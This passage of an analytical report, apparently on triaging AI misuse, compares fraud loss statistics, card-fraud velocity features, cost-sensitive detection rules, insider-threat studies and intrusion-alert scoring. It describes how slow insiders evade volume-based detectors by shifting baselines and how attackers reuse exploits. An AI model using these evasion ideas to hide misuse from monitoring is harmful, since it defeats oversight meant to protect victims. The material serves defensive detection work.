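| US: phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,127 |
| US: extortion | 89,129 | $122 million | $1,374 |
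| US: investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| US: business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| UK: remote purchase fraud | 3,196,962 | £423.5 million | £132 |
| UK: investment scams | 14,893 | £221.5 million | £14,900 |
| UK: CEO scams | 197 | £5.6 million | £28,000 |

In business email compromise, criminals break into or imitate a company's email to redirect a payment. In a CEO scam, the criminal similarly poses as the boss. Remote purchase fraud is the use of stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post. It is the most common type of fraud in Britain and causes the largest total losses, so ranking types by number of cases would have correctly put it first. In the American figures, the same method would have put phishing first, although 12 other types cost more.

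A rank correlation shows how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Calculated from all the types in each report, the correlations are:

| | Number of cases and total loss | Number of cases and average loss |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, 26 types | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| UK Finance, 17 types | 0.65 | −0.79 |

Common frauds tend to cost more in total, partly because the total is the number of cases multiplied by the average loss. But in the American data the number of cases does not predict the average loss, and in the British data the more common types usually have smaller losses per case. A government choosing which fraud to campaign against needs the totals, but a reviewer who has time for only one of two cases has to compare how much each could cost.

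Some of the contrast arises because the FBI assigns each complaint only one type. If a phishing email led to a fraudulent transfer, the loss may appear under business email compromise, so the average loss for phishing probably understates the losses it leads to.

Within one type of fraud, the number of complaints or victims can be a good guide to the losses. Between 2023 and 2025, American complaints about investment fraud rose by 84% and the losses by 89%, so the average loss per complaint hardly changed. According to the FBI, a call-centre network in India took more than $48.7 million from over 600 Americans, and a group that targeted older people took about $40 million from over 500, which is roughly $80,000 per victim in both cases. For these two groups, the number of victims is a fair measure of the scale of the crime, as the number of messages was for the dating-app network. Counts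 aren't always this reliable. Complaints about goods that never arrived or that buyers never paid for fell by 2% between 2023 and 2024, while the losses rose by 154%.

Complaints count victims, however, and a monitoring team usually has a count of what an account did. UK Finance has a closer equivalent for frauds in which the criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves, because it records the number of payments as well as the number of cases:

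| Type of scam | Payments per case | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 9.7 | £6,200 |
| Investment | 3.8 | £14,900 |
| Invoice and mandate | 1.6 | £17,900 |
| Purchase | 1.5 | £670 |
| CEO | 1.3 | £28,000 |

In an invoice or mandate scam, a criminal persuades the victim to pay a genuine bill into the wrong account. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for something that never arrives. Both types involve about the same number of payments on average, but the invoice scam costs 27 times as much. Romance scams involve the most payments and CEO scams the fewest, yet the average CEO scam costs more than four times as much as the average romance scam. These are averages for each type of scam, so the number of payments could still be related to losses among romance scams alone.

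### Why counting works for stolen cards

Banks use counts mainly to recognise fraud. A *velocity feature* is a count or total of recent activity on a card or account, such as the number of purchases in the past hour or the amount spent in the past week. A bank's software combines these figures with the details of each new payment to estimate the probability of fraud.

Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues (2016), in *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection*, give an example of one customer's transactions:

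| Time | Transaction | Amount | Transactions in the previous 24 hours | Total in the previous 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January, 18:20 | Shop, Luxembourg | €250 | 0 | €0 |
| 1 January, 20:35 | Shop, Luxembourg | €400 | 1 | €250 |
| 1 January, 22:30 | Cash machine, Luxembourg | €250 | 2 | €650 |
| 2 January, 00:50 | Shop, Germany | €50 | 3 | €900 |
| 2 January, 19:18 | Shop, Germany | €100 | 3 | €700 |

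The first German purchase is the smallest in the table, and €50 is not an unusual amount to spend in a shop. It looks more unusual when the record also shows that €900 has left the account in less than seven hours. The researchers calculated such figures for periods from one hour to a week, and made separate counts for purchases in the same country, of the same type or from the same kind of merchant.

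The researchers tested the method on 236,735 transactions from a large European card processor, of which 1.5% were fraudulent. They trained several kinds of model, first on the details of each payment alone and then with the velocity features added, and measured how much money each would have saved on transactions it had not been trained on. The basic counts and totals at least doubled the average savings. The paper describes the gain as a doubling in one place and as a 201% increase, which would be a tripling, in another. Adding the narrower counts, such as recent purchases of the same type in the same country, raised savings by a further 16%.

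This is strong evidence that recent activity helps to detect card fraud. *An intelligent payment card fraud detection system* (2024) compared 13 models on public and real card data and also found such features effective. But Correa Bahnsen and colleagues could not publish the effect of each feature because the data came from a financial company, so their results don't show how much the number of purchases contributed compared with the amounts.

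Spending volume helps banks detect stolen cards because thieves typically spend as much as possible as quickly as possible, before the owner notices and the bank blocks the card, as Bolton and Hand (2002) explain in *Statistical Fraud Detection*. Banks can also compare this spending with the owner's habits. Many customers' total spending rises in a nearly straight line over time, so a sudden change in the slope stands out.

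The amount a thief takes is roughly

amount taken = spending per day × days until somebody stops it

If a stolen card's owner will report it missing tomorrow whatever the thief does, the thief can steal more only by spending faster. Criminals who break into a bank account face the same time limit. The FBI describes account takeovers in which criminals make 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. The roughly 4,700 complaints about account takeover in 2025 involved losses of $359.7 million, or about $76,500 each. In these cases, a burst of activity is good evidence of a serious fraud in progress.

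### Patient fraud on accounts that look normal

A criminal who can delay discovery doesn't need to steal quickly. Someone who takes €50 a day from a stolen card for 200 days steals €10,000, which does more damage than taking €2,000 in one day. The small daily amount may also help the slower criminal avoid discovery for longer.

Bolton and Hand distinguish the use of stolen cards from *application fraud*, in which someone uses false personal details to get a new card. In application fraud, no owner will miss the card, so the bank may suspect nothing until a repayment is overdue. The bank also has no honest history to compare the spending with. An applicant who immediately buys a great deal will attract attention, but may go unnoticed by spending like an ordinary new customer.

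Investment and romance scams are even harder to detect from the speed of payments, since the victims make the payments from their own accounts. UK Finance explains that investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. Romance scammers also tend to start with small requests while they build trust. Victims can take years to realise what has happened.

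Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. According to the FBI, the scammers get to know the victim, introduce a fake trading platform and display invented profits so that the victim invests more. They may also offer the victim loans to invest. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees, then disappear. FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of these scams during the year, and 78% did not know they were being scammed. If a bank had phoned those customers to ask whether they had authorised a payment, they would have said yes.

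Large payments can look normal. UK Finance says invoice scams are hard to spot partly because businesses often make such payments. Business accounts made up 68% of the losses from these scams in Britain. Theft by an employee can also be hard to spot, because handling the employer's money is part of the job.

In one American case, the recipient's identity was more useful for detecting fraud than the number of transfers. In March 2025, a criminal tricked a house buyer in Missouri into wiring over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI had the bank freeze the account. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account in a single transfer, which would hardly have stood out as a burst of activity. The bank recognised the account from the earlier case and alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

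Bolton and Hand found that connections could also help identify telephone fraudsters. After a phone company disconnected a fraudster, they would often call the same numbers from another account. An investigator could therefore recognise the new account from the numbers called, even if there were few calls.

Thieves can also hide high volume by spreading it over many cards. British banks recorded 44% more cases of card fraud in 2025 than in 2018, but losses were 11% lower. The average remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132. UK Finance attributes much of this fall to one-time passcodes and other checks, which criminals now get around by deceiving customers. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller transactions to avoid the banks' defences. If so, cases have risen partly because the banks have made each one less profitable, and the increase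 would be a sign that the defences are working.

### Counting money instead of cases

A bank that wants to reduce losses should not treat a missed €20 fraud and a missed €20,000 fraud as equal mistakes. *Cost-sensitive detection* gives each mistake its own price. Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud*, derive a simple rule from two assumptions. Checking a payment costs a fixed amount c, whether or not it turns out to be fraudulent. Missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment, A. If the probability of fraud is p, letting the payment through has an expected cost of p × A, so the bank should check it when

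p × A > c, or equivalently p > c / A

Suppose checking a payment for fraud costs a bank €10. A €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of €100, so the bank should check it even though it is probably genuine. A €12 payment with an 80% chance of being fraudulent has an expected loss of €9.60, so checking it isn't worth the money.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, not just a ranking of payments by suspicion, because the bank multiplies the probability by the payment amount. If the software gives a 10% probability of fraud to payments that are fraudulent only 0.5% of the time, the expected loss on the €1,000 payment is €5 rather than €100, and the check costs more than it saves.

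Researchers can judge a whole detector in the same way. The measure that Correa Bahnsen and colleagues used is

savings = (amounts of the frauds caught − cost of all checks) / amounts of all frauds

In a hypothetical set of ten frauds, nine are for €50 and one is for €5,000. One detector catches the nine small frauds and another catches only the large one. Each flags 20 payments, which cost €200 in total to check. After subtracting that cost, the first detector saves 5% of the money by catching 90% of the cases, while the second saves 88% by catching 10%.

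In Correa Bahnsen and colleagues' experiments, the best results came from a decision tree that took these costs into account during training and also had the velocity features. Activity counts and costs are therefore both useful, because recent activity helps estimate the probability of fraud and the amount shows how much that probability matters.

A bank that judges fraud by the purchase amount may ignore small frauds, including those that lead to large ones. For example, a thief might buy a €5 coffee to test whether a card works. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues suggest using the credit still available on the card, which the thief could spend next, as the cost of a missed fraud. If there is a 2% chance that the coffee purchase is fraudulent, the expected loss is €0.10 based on the purchase amount, but €160 based on available credit if the card has €8,000 left.

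Höppner and colleagues' basic rule also leaves out the innocent customer. *FraudFox* (2026), which deals with fraudulent orders, calls it wrong to decide by the probability of fraud times the price alone. It adds the cost of annoying an honest buyer, who may spend less in future or need a voucher as an apology. If that costs f, the simple rule becomes

p × A > c + (1 − p) × f

If f is €50, the right-hand side for the €1,000 payment rises to €55, and the check is still worthwhile. If f is €150, the right-hand side rises to €145, and the bank should let the payment through. An AI company faces a similar cost when it bans or investigates someone who has done nothing wrong.

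These rules assume that the bank can make every check that pays for itself. When it can't, the natural choice is to start with the payments that have the highest expected loss. A €5,000 payment with a 4% chance of fraud (an expected loss of €200) would come before a €100 payment with a 90% chance (€90). *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) adds that a model trained for general accuracy may rank cases badly when reviewers can read only the top of the list. Its method maximises the share of frauds caught, so it would still give small and large frauds the same weight.

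The number of alerts matters as well as their order. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of instant-payment fraud with a limited number of analysts, compared two policies that both became stricter as the queue grew. One used a quota, flagging the highest-scoring share of payments each hour, and the other flagged payments above a probability threshold. When analysts had half their usual capacity, the share of money lost was about 40% under the quota and 31% under the threshold, partly because more alerts expired under the quota. A fixed quota makes analysts read weak cases in quiet hours and miss strong ones in busy hours. The quota did better only when the scoring system no longer distinguished fraudulent payments from legitimate ones well.

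### What an AI company cannot copy

The closest parallel to a stolen card is a stolen API key. The thief has to use it before the owner notices, and the owner's normal traffic provides a baseline for comparison, so velocity features should help find hijacked accounts. An actor who opens a new account is more like an application fraudster, because the account has no legitimate history and no other owner to report the misuse. They can work slowly, so a normal request count is weak evidence of innocence.

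The decision rule is harder to apply to AI misuse. A bank knows the amount of a payment when it arrives, whereas an AI company that finds a user writing malware doesn't know how much harm the malware will cause. It might never run, or it might shut down a hospital. The company also rarely finds out later. Fraud victims can see money missing from their accounts and have a reason to report it, since banks often refund them. People who read covert propaganda, or whose records a spy has copied, may never realize it, and those who do will seldom know that an AI model was involved.

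The FBI has begun to label complaints that mention AI. It received 22,364 of them in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 each. That is nearly twice the average for all complaints, but it doesn't show that AI made the frauds worse, because victims may be more likely to mention AI when a scam is elaborate.

Reported losses are an incomplete measure of harm, even for the crimes in the FBI's figures. The average reported loss from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, was about $9,000, less than half the average for all complaints. The FBI calls the ransomware total artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business, working time and repairs, and because some organisations report no loss at all.

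The gap is wider for sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish intimate pictures. Victims under 20 made 11,316 of the complaints in 2025 and lost about $115 each, while victims aged 60 or over lost about $2,400 each. Prioritizing cases by money lost would give an older victim's case about 21 times the weight of a younger victim's. It would also rank both far below an ordinary investment scam, although the FBI referred more than 5,700 sextortion submissions involving minors to the child protection clearinghouse NCMEC.

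An AI company would therefore have to estimate harm in some other unit, and its estimates would be rough. They could still improve on a count, because cases can differ so much in harm. The average business email compromise costs over 100 times as much as the average phishing complaint. Suppose a reviewer thinks one case has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm and another has an 80% chance of causing 10. The expected harms are 50 and 8 units. The first case should take priority even if the reviewer has overestimated its harm by a factor of five.

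## Evidence from insider-threat research

*Insiders* are employees, contractors or business partners who misuse their access to an organisation's systems. Theft and other harm by insiders is hard to spot because it resembles their ordinary work. People who misuse AI models are in a similar position, because they also have ordinary access and many of their requests could come from a programmer or a security tester.

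### Slow fraud in American finance

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 frauds in the American financial sector, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. The researchers, from the CERT computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, took the cases from US Secret Service files. They chose frauds from 2005 onwards that involved computers and had left enough evidence to study in detail. Courts found all but one of the insiders guilty.

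The researchers could reconstruct a timeline for 47 of the insiders. On average, these people had worked for their employer for more than five years before the fraud began, and it went undetected for almost 32 months.

The study's first finding is that "low and slow" offenders did more damage and escaped detection for longer. They escaped detection for longer by definition, because the researchers divided the cases by duration. Frauds lasting 32 months or more cost $479,000 on average and shorter ones $382,750, a difference of 25%. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive correlation between duration and loss in the data. The comparison also seems to leave out the largest case, a $28 million fraud, since even a group of 40 cases that included it would average at least $700,000. Including it could have widened the gap or reversed it.

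The evidence on pace is more useful for triage. The long frauds involved 132 thefts on average, but one involved 756, and without it the average falls to 58, or fewer than two thefts a month. These averages imply that the researchers knew the number of thefts in only nine or ten long cases. Still, they suggest that a long fraud can have a high total but a low rate, so an alarm based on transactions per day could miss a fraud that a count over several years might catch. The long frauds also took much less money per month, which may have drawn less attention.

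Managers also caused larger losses than other employees. The median loss was $200,106 for the 31 managers and $112,188 for the 30 other employees whose role the researchers knew. (The study's executive summary wrongly calls these figures averages.) The averages were $1.5 million and $288,000, but one very large case inflates the managers' figure. If that case was the $28 million fraud, the other 30 managers averaged about $620,000.

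Managers' frauds lasted 33 months on average, and non-managers' frauds lasted 18. Dividing each group's median loss by its average duration gives roughly $6,000 a month for both. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that managers cost their employers more mainly because their frauds lasted longer. Cummings and colleagues think that managers had better access to information and less supervision.

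Among the junior staff, the fastest thieves were not the costliest:

| Job | Insiders | Average duration | Average loss | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 | $11,627 |
| Customer service | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 | $18,350 |
| Technical | 4 | 26 months | $104,430 | $4,041 |
| Analysis | 3 | 20 months | $54,785 | $2,785 |

Ranking the groups by monthly loss would put customer service staff first, although the accountants caused more than twice as much loss per case. The groups are small, so one unusual case could change the order.

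Some of the thefts involved hardly any activity. A branch manager gave an outsider the account details of 25 customers over three months, and the outsider's associates used them to withdraw $228,000. The manager passed on the details of about two customers a week, in a job where looking up customers is routine.

In the cases where the researchers knew how the fraud was discovered, audits uncovered 41%; complaints, suspicious colleagues and other non-technical means uncovered 39%; and software uncovered only 6%. The software may have stopped other frauds before they reached the Secret Service, so these figures don't prove that it was useless.

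### PRODIGAL and the personal baseline

Researchers need complete records of what employees do to test whether software can find insiders from unusual volume, but companies seldom share them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, obtained such records from an unnamed company and funded a detection system called PRODIGAL. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the first results.

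The company had about 5,500 computer users, each with roughly 1,000 recorded actions a day. A *red team*, a group that plays the attackers, based attacks on real insider cases and added records of these attacks to the logs of real employees. PRODIGAL's developers learned which employees' logs contained the attacks only after running their detectors. In the main scenario, three colleagues copied technical files to removable drives to start a rival company.

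PRODIGAL calculated over 100 features of each person's activity, mostly counts and ratios. They included attachments sent, files copied to removable drives, print jobs and the number of machines a person logged in to. A count means little until one decides what to compare it with. A simple way to compare it with the person's own habits is

z = (x − m) / s

where x is today's count, m is the person's average and s is the standard deviation of their daily counts. Suppose one employee usually copies five files a day with a standard deviation of five, and today copies 50. Their z is 9. A colleague who averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and copies 250 today, has a z of only 1, although they copied five times as many files. PRODIGAL's most successful version used percentiles instead, ranking each day among all of that person's days.

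The table shows how many of the days with inserted attacks each detector ranked near the top, where a "day" is one employee's activity on one day. There were 98 such days in September 2012 and 44 in October.

| What the detector used | September, top 500 | September, top 5,000 | October, top 500 | October, top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, compared with the person's own days | 3 | 72 | 5 | 37 |
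| All features, raw values | 10 | 56 | 0 | 20 |
| File activity | 17 | 54 | 2 | 31 |
| Web activity | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A pattern designed for theft led by one ambitious employee | 43 | 48 | 12 | 15 |

The personal baseline worked best for an analyst who could read 5,000 days, finding 72 of the 98 attack days in September. Its AUROC was also higher than that of the raw values in both months, at 0.97 and 0.98 compared with 0.88 and 0.91. The two versions may have differed in other settings, so the baseline might not explain the whole gap.

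But an analyst with time to review only 500 days would have found three of the September attack days using the personal baseline, ten using the raw values, and 43 using the detector designed for this kind of theft. That detector used file activity among groups of people who messaged each other, and suspicious phrases in their messages. Unusual behaviour has many innocent causes, such as a deadline or a new project, so the most unusual days are not necessarily the most suspicious. The specialised detector also ignored days that did not fit its assumptions, and it missed most of the attack days in October.

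The thieves copied files but hardly used the web, so the file detector worked and the web detector did no better than chance. Volume features can therefore detect only attacks that increase the specific activity they count.

In *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, Young, Memory and colleagues report that the inserted actions made up only about 0.5% to 0.6% of the thieves' activity in October. A monthly total would therefore have shown almost no increase. However, the thieves' file activity surged over five consecutive days. The best detector ranked one of these days 17th for the first group of thieves and 13th for the second, out of about 150,000.

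Over eight months and 13 attack scenarios, the personal baseline was the best detector only in September and October 2012. Methods that used raw values were best in three other months, and comparisons with the rest of the company were best in the remaining three. A combination of detectors had a monthly AUROC between 0.72 and 0.90. It did worst in November, when the attacks included impersonation, unusual encryption and a logic bomb, which is malicious code set to go off later. Each monthly figure combines all of that month's attacks, so it does not show which of these the combination missed.

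Each inserted attack also began and ended within a calendar month. According to Young and colleagues, CERT found that two thirds of known insider attacks develop that quickly, but the financial frauds went on for years. Young and colleagues warn that insiders who turn malicious gradually can make their misuse look normal by shifting the baseline. For example, someone who copies 5% more files each week will be copying more than 12 times as many after a year, though no week differs much from the one before.

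### Whether something happened and how much

Most researchers have no access to data like PRODIGAL's and use the CERT dataset, which simulates office activity and was created at the same Carnegie Mellon centre. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one popular version covers 1,000 simulated employees and about 32.8 million actions, including 7,316 that experts inserted to represent malicious activity by 70 insiders. A larger version has 2,000 employees and 99 insiders.

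Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, used the larger version to separate two kinds of evidence. For each period of an hour or two, they recorded whether an employee did a type of activity, such as using a removable drive, and how much of it they did. They trained a neural network to reproduce normal periods and treated those it reproduced badly as suspicious. They then looked for the weighting of the two kinds of evidence that identified the most attacks with the fewest false alarms.

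For brief attacks, the best weighting gave almost no weight to the amount of activity. The insider was detectable because something happened when it normally did not. The amount helped detect longer attacks, but how much depended on the settings. With 12-hour windows, the best weighting for these attacks used the amount alone. Adding innocent colleagues' activity made brief attacks much harder to detect but hardly affected detection of long ones.

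*Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021) describes one of the brief scenarios, which lasts about a day and a half, as IT sabotage. A single model trained for all scenarios had a high AUROC of 0.98 on it, but its average precision, roughly the share of alerts that are real across different thresholds, was only 0.23. Training the model for brief attacks alone raised average precision to 0.81.

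Beadles and Cain also tried combining evidence over six days. For the brief attacks, scoring each employee by their two most suspicious days worked better than using the top three. This suggests that adding up many days can dilute the evidence of a short attack, and that a person's most suspicious days may be more informative than the total.

These results are probably too favourable. The researchers chose the weights using the same data they used to measure performance. Except where they added noise, the test data also contained only the insiders' activity, so attacks were far more common than in a real company. Beadles and Cain treat the dataset as a controlled experiment, not as a guide to how a detector would perform in use.

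Requiring several kinds of evidence can reduce false alarms. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that threshold rules produced about 80 false alarms a day on the smaller CERT dataset, compared with six when the system also required supporting evidence from behaviour, emails or the sequence of events. The paper mistakenly describes the data as coming from a real company.

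A rule that requires two different warning signs cannot flag harmful cases that have only one. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates such a case, in which a careless employee leaves a password or access key in a code change. Another simulated insider copies files on one day, compresses them the next and moves them out on the third, so a reviewer who looks at each day separately never sees the whole theft.

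### Why simulated attacks flatter detectors

The people who build a simulation decide both how an attacker behaves and how much everyone else's behavior varies. Suppose simulated employees open 50 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulated thief opens 100, which is five standard deviations above the average. If daily counts follow a normal distribution, an alarm set at 100 files will almost never go off for an innocent employee. But if the standard deviation in a real office is 30, the same alarm will go off for about 5% of innocent employees each day, or roughly 48 false alarms a day in a company of 1,000 people.

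*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper on insider detection at Google, criticises the CERT dataset because innocent behaviour at Google is much more varied than the dataset's random sampling would produce. Detectors tested on CERT's more predictable employees may therefore appear to raise far fewer false alarms than they would in practice. *Chimera* (2025) adds that the attack scenarios in existing datasets often appear ad hoc. Flynt reports that existing detectors average an F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data but 0.83 on Chimera's more varied simulation. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks found.

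PRODIGAL used real employees' activity as the background, but its attacks were still artificial. Its red team added misconduct to a normal month's work, whereas a real thief might neglect their job or disguise the copying of files as part of a real project.

### Mass copying and single documents

Some of the most damaging insiders acted on a large scale. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents. A sudden jump in copying is a reasonable warning of a leak like this, and comparing each person's copying with their own usual level can reveal it even in an office where others handle more files every day.

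The number of files affected is a weak indicator of the damage. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center's *Insider Threat Study* (2004) describes a logic bomb that deleted 10 billion files at a financial company, which spent about $3 million on repairs. Another insider in the same study cost a bank over $600 million.

Kantchelian and colleagues argue that detectors based on volume catch only flagrant thefts, after the fact, and miss an employee who takes one critical document, such as the plans for a chip. Facade, a system Google has used since 2018, therefore scores each access by how well the document fits the person. One neural network describes the person by their role, team and meetings, and another describes the document by who has opened it before. The system flags the access if the two descriptions are far apart.

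In tests with simulated attacks, Facade could detect a single illegitimate access with a false alarm rate as low as 0.0003%. At 10 million events a day, that would mean about 30 false alarms, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 0.1%. Like risk-based alerting, Facade can also combine one person's suspicious events, so it still uses volume, but only after setting aside activity that fits the person's job. An AI company would find this hard to copy because it seldom knows a user's job or colleagues.

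### The insiders nobody has caught

The Carnegie Mellon study includes only cases that someone detected and reported. Cummings and colleagues acknowledge that employers often avoid prosecution because of the cost, difficulty or bad publicity, so the cases may not be typical. Banned AI accounts have a similar selection problem, but in the insider study the missing cases directly affect the claim about slow offenders.

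Suppose equal numbers of noisy and quiet insiders start stealing at the same time. Every month, the employer has a 10% chance of catching each noisy insider who is still at large and a 1% chance of catching each quiet one. After three years, it will have caught about 98% of the noisy insiders but only 30% of the quiet ones, so noisy insiders will outnumber quiet ones in its records by more than three to one.

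The records would also make quiet insiders seem easier to catch than they are. If a quiet insider has a 1% chance of being caught each month, detection takes 100 months on average, but those caught within three years would have lasted an average of only about 17 months. The Carnegie Mellon study's 32-month average may also be too low because it cannot include frauds that were still running.

The effect of the missing cases on the relation between volume and harm is harder to determine. If many of them involve thieves who slowly steal a great deal, volume is a worse guide to harm than the known cases suggest. If most are petty thefts, adding them would strengthen the link between low volume and low harm. There is some evidence that serious cases go unnoticed. Within weeks of starting to use Facade, Google found several high-profile malicious events that nobody had suspected.

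Artificial attacks do not remove this bias, because PRODIGAL's red team modelled its scenarios on documented insiders. The researchers also treated the activity of all 5,500 real employees as innocent, so if one of them was stealing, detecting it would have counted as a false alarm. A company that investigates only its busiest employees creates a similar bias in its own data, because nearly all the insiders it finds will be busy.

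## Evidence from intrusion analytics

Corporate security teams are also short of staff time, and many of their alerts come from automated attacks that try the same technique on every target. Research on the economics of computer crime helps explain why the attackers who trigger the most alerts are often not the ones who do a victim the most harm.

### Scalable and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divided attacks by how their cost grows. A *scalable attack*, such as a phishing email sent to everyone, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A *targeted attack* takes separate effort for each victim. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, put the difference in terms of C(N), the cost of attacking N people:

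scalable: C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N)

targeted: C(N) ∝ N

The first line means that doubling the number of people targeted costs far less than twice as much. The second means that cost rises in proportion to the number. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains that once an attacker has set up the equipment, sending ten million phishing emails takes hardly more time or money than sending five million. A mass attacker therefore has little reason to leave anybody out.

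Suppose one criminal emails ten million people, one in 100,000 falls for it, and each victim loses $100. The criminal makes $10,000. A second criminal researches 20 companies, breaks into two of them and takes $50,000 from each, making $100,000. A count of messages would show ten million for the first and perhaps a few dozen for the second.

Mass attackers are also easier to notice. Herley points out that an attack on millions of people alerts defenders and rival criminals, so defences improve and competition grows. Their profits can be small too. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

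Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average. Such victims are rare. Herley's 2010 paper notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, which means that an attacker who pays for each attempt should ignore nearly everyone. The attacker also has to work out who the good victims are. If a fraction d of the population would be profitable to attack, and at least a fraction T of the attacks must succeed to cover the costs, the attacker needs a sign that satisfies

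(share of good victims who show it) / (share of others who show it) ≥ T / d

If one person in 10,000 is a good victim and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a sign that is about 500 times as common among good victims as among everyone else. Suppose that, in a population of a million, half of the 100 good victims and 0.1% of the others show a sign. An attacker who targeted everyone with that sign would reach 50 good victims and about 1,000 bad ones, a success rate of nearly one in 20, but would miss the other 50 good victims. Attackers therefore face the same base-rate problem as defenders.

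Herley's model is based on the number of victims, but an AI company counts requests, and the two numbers can be very different. GTG-1002 made thousands of requests but targeted only about 30 organisations, while a mass attacker might use an AI model just once, to write the email. Herley's profit condition also applies only to criminals who want money. A state espionage group can spend more on attacking a victim than the stolen data would sell for.

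AI may also change which attacks are scalable. Herley classes an attack as non-scalable if the attacker can't automate it completely, and gives the example of the later stages of "Nigerian" advance-fee scams, in which the scammer has to manipulate each victim personally. In the dating-app network that Anthropic found, Claude did much of this kind of work. When a model does this work, a fraud can generate a high volume of activity and still seriously harm individual victims.

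### Attackers who reuse what works

A mass attacker can be very active without using many methods. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, start from the fact that it takes time and skill to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. Once an exploit works, reusing it costs almost nothing. The owners of vulnerable machines install repairs slowly, so the old exploit keeps finding victims, and a sensible attacker puts off writing a new one. In the model, the best time to switch is

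T* = (1/δ) · log( C/r − M · δ/(λ + δ) )

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue from each machine, M the number of extra machines that the new exploit would open up, λ the rate at which owners repair their machines and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. A costly exploit lengthens the wait, and a large number of extra machines shortens it. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens up no extra machines, so attackers have little reason to write one.

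Allodi and colleagues tested this with records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years. They analysed about 2.3 million records, each pairing an earlier and a later attack on similar machines. As they predicted, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one in all four categories of software they examined. Later attacks became more likely to use a new flaw only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

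Internet Explorer was only an apparent exception to the rule. Attackers used two exploits for the same version, but the second was the first with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so writing it took almost no effort.

The result is only a tendency, since the statistical model explains about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that only a few people can write good exploits. The records do not identify individual attackers, and the theory does not cover the specialised groups that pick their targets. The study therefore supports the claim that high volume can go with a narrow range of methods, but it can't show that dangerous groups use more methods.

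The data are from 2013. If AI models make exploits much easier to write, C falls and the formula gives a shorter wait, so even lazy attackers may start to vary their methods. The median of 16 techniques among Anthropic's banned accounts fits this, although a technique is a much broader category than an exploit. Someone who used ten exploits against ten web servers could still be recorded as using only one technique.

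### Scoring alerts by their order

If repetition is cheap, a ranking should give little credit for it. Hassan, Bates and Marino (2020), in *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems*, describe a system called RapSheet that does this by asking which alerts caused one another and whether they follow the usual order of an attack. It works on top of endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers, and proceeds as follows:

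1. The endpoint software raises an alert when an event matches a rule for an ATT&CK technique.
2. RapSheet uses the computer's logs to draw a graph of causes, showing which program started another program, changed a file or opened a connection.
3. It traces each alert back to the earliest alert in the same chain of causes, and puts everything that followed from that first alert into one group.
4. It sorts the alerts in the group by time.
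5. It gives each alert up to 15 points, calculated as twice its typical severity plus its likelihood of success. Both ratings run from one to five and come from MITRE where MITRE has published them.
6. It finds the longest series of alerts whose tactics follow the order in ATT&CK, skipping any that don't fit, and multiplies their points.

For example, malware often changes a setting so that it starts whenever the user logs in. MITRE rates this technique as medium for both severity and likelihood, so an alert for it gets 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 points.

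An attacker can't lower the score by adding irrelevant steps, because RapSheet skips them. Changing the order of the real steps could lower it, but this is often impossible. For example, an intruder usually has to find other machines on the network before moving to them.

### A scanner, a busy server and an intruder

In this example, three machines trigger alerts worth 9 points each. The first is a company's web server, which an internet scanner probes 5,000 times for known flaws. The second is a server on which six unrelated programs each do something harmless that matches a rule for a different attack tactic. On the third, an intruder runs a malicious program, uses it to gain administrator rights, steals a password and logs in to another computer.

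| | Scanner | Busy server | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 5,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Total points | 45,000 | 54 | 36 |
| Different tactics | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Longest linked sequence | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sequence score | 9 | 9 | 6,561 |

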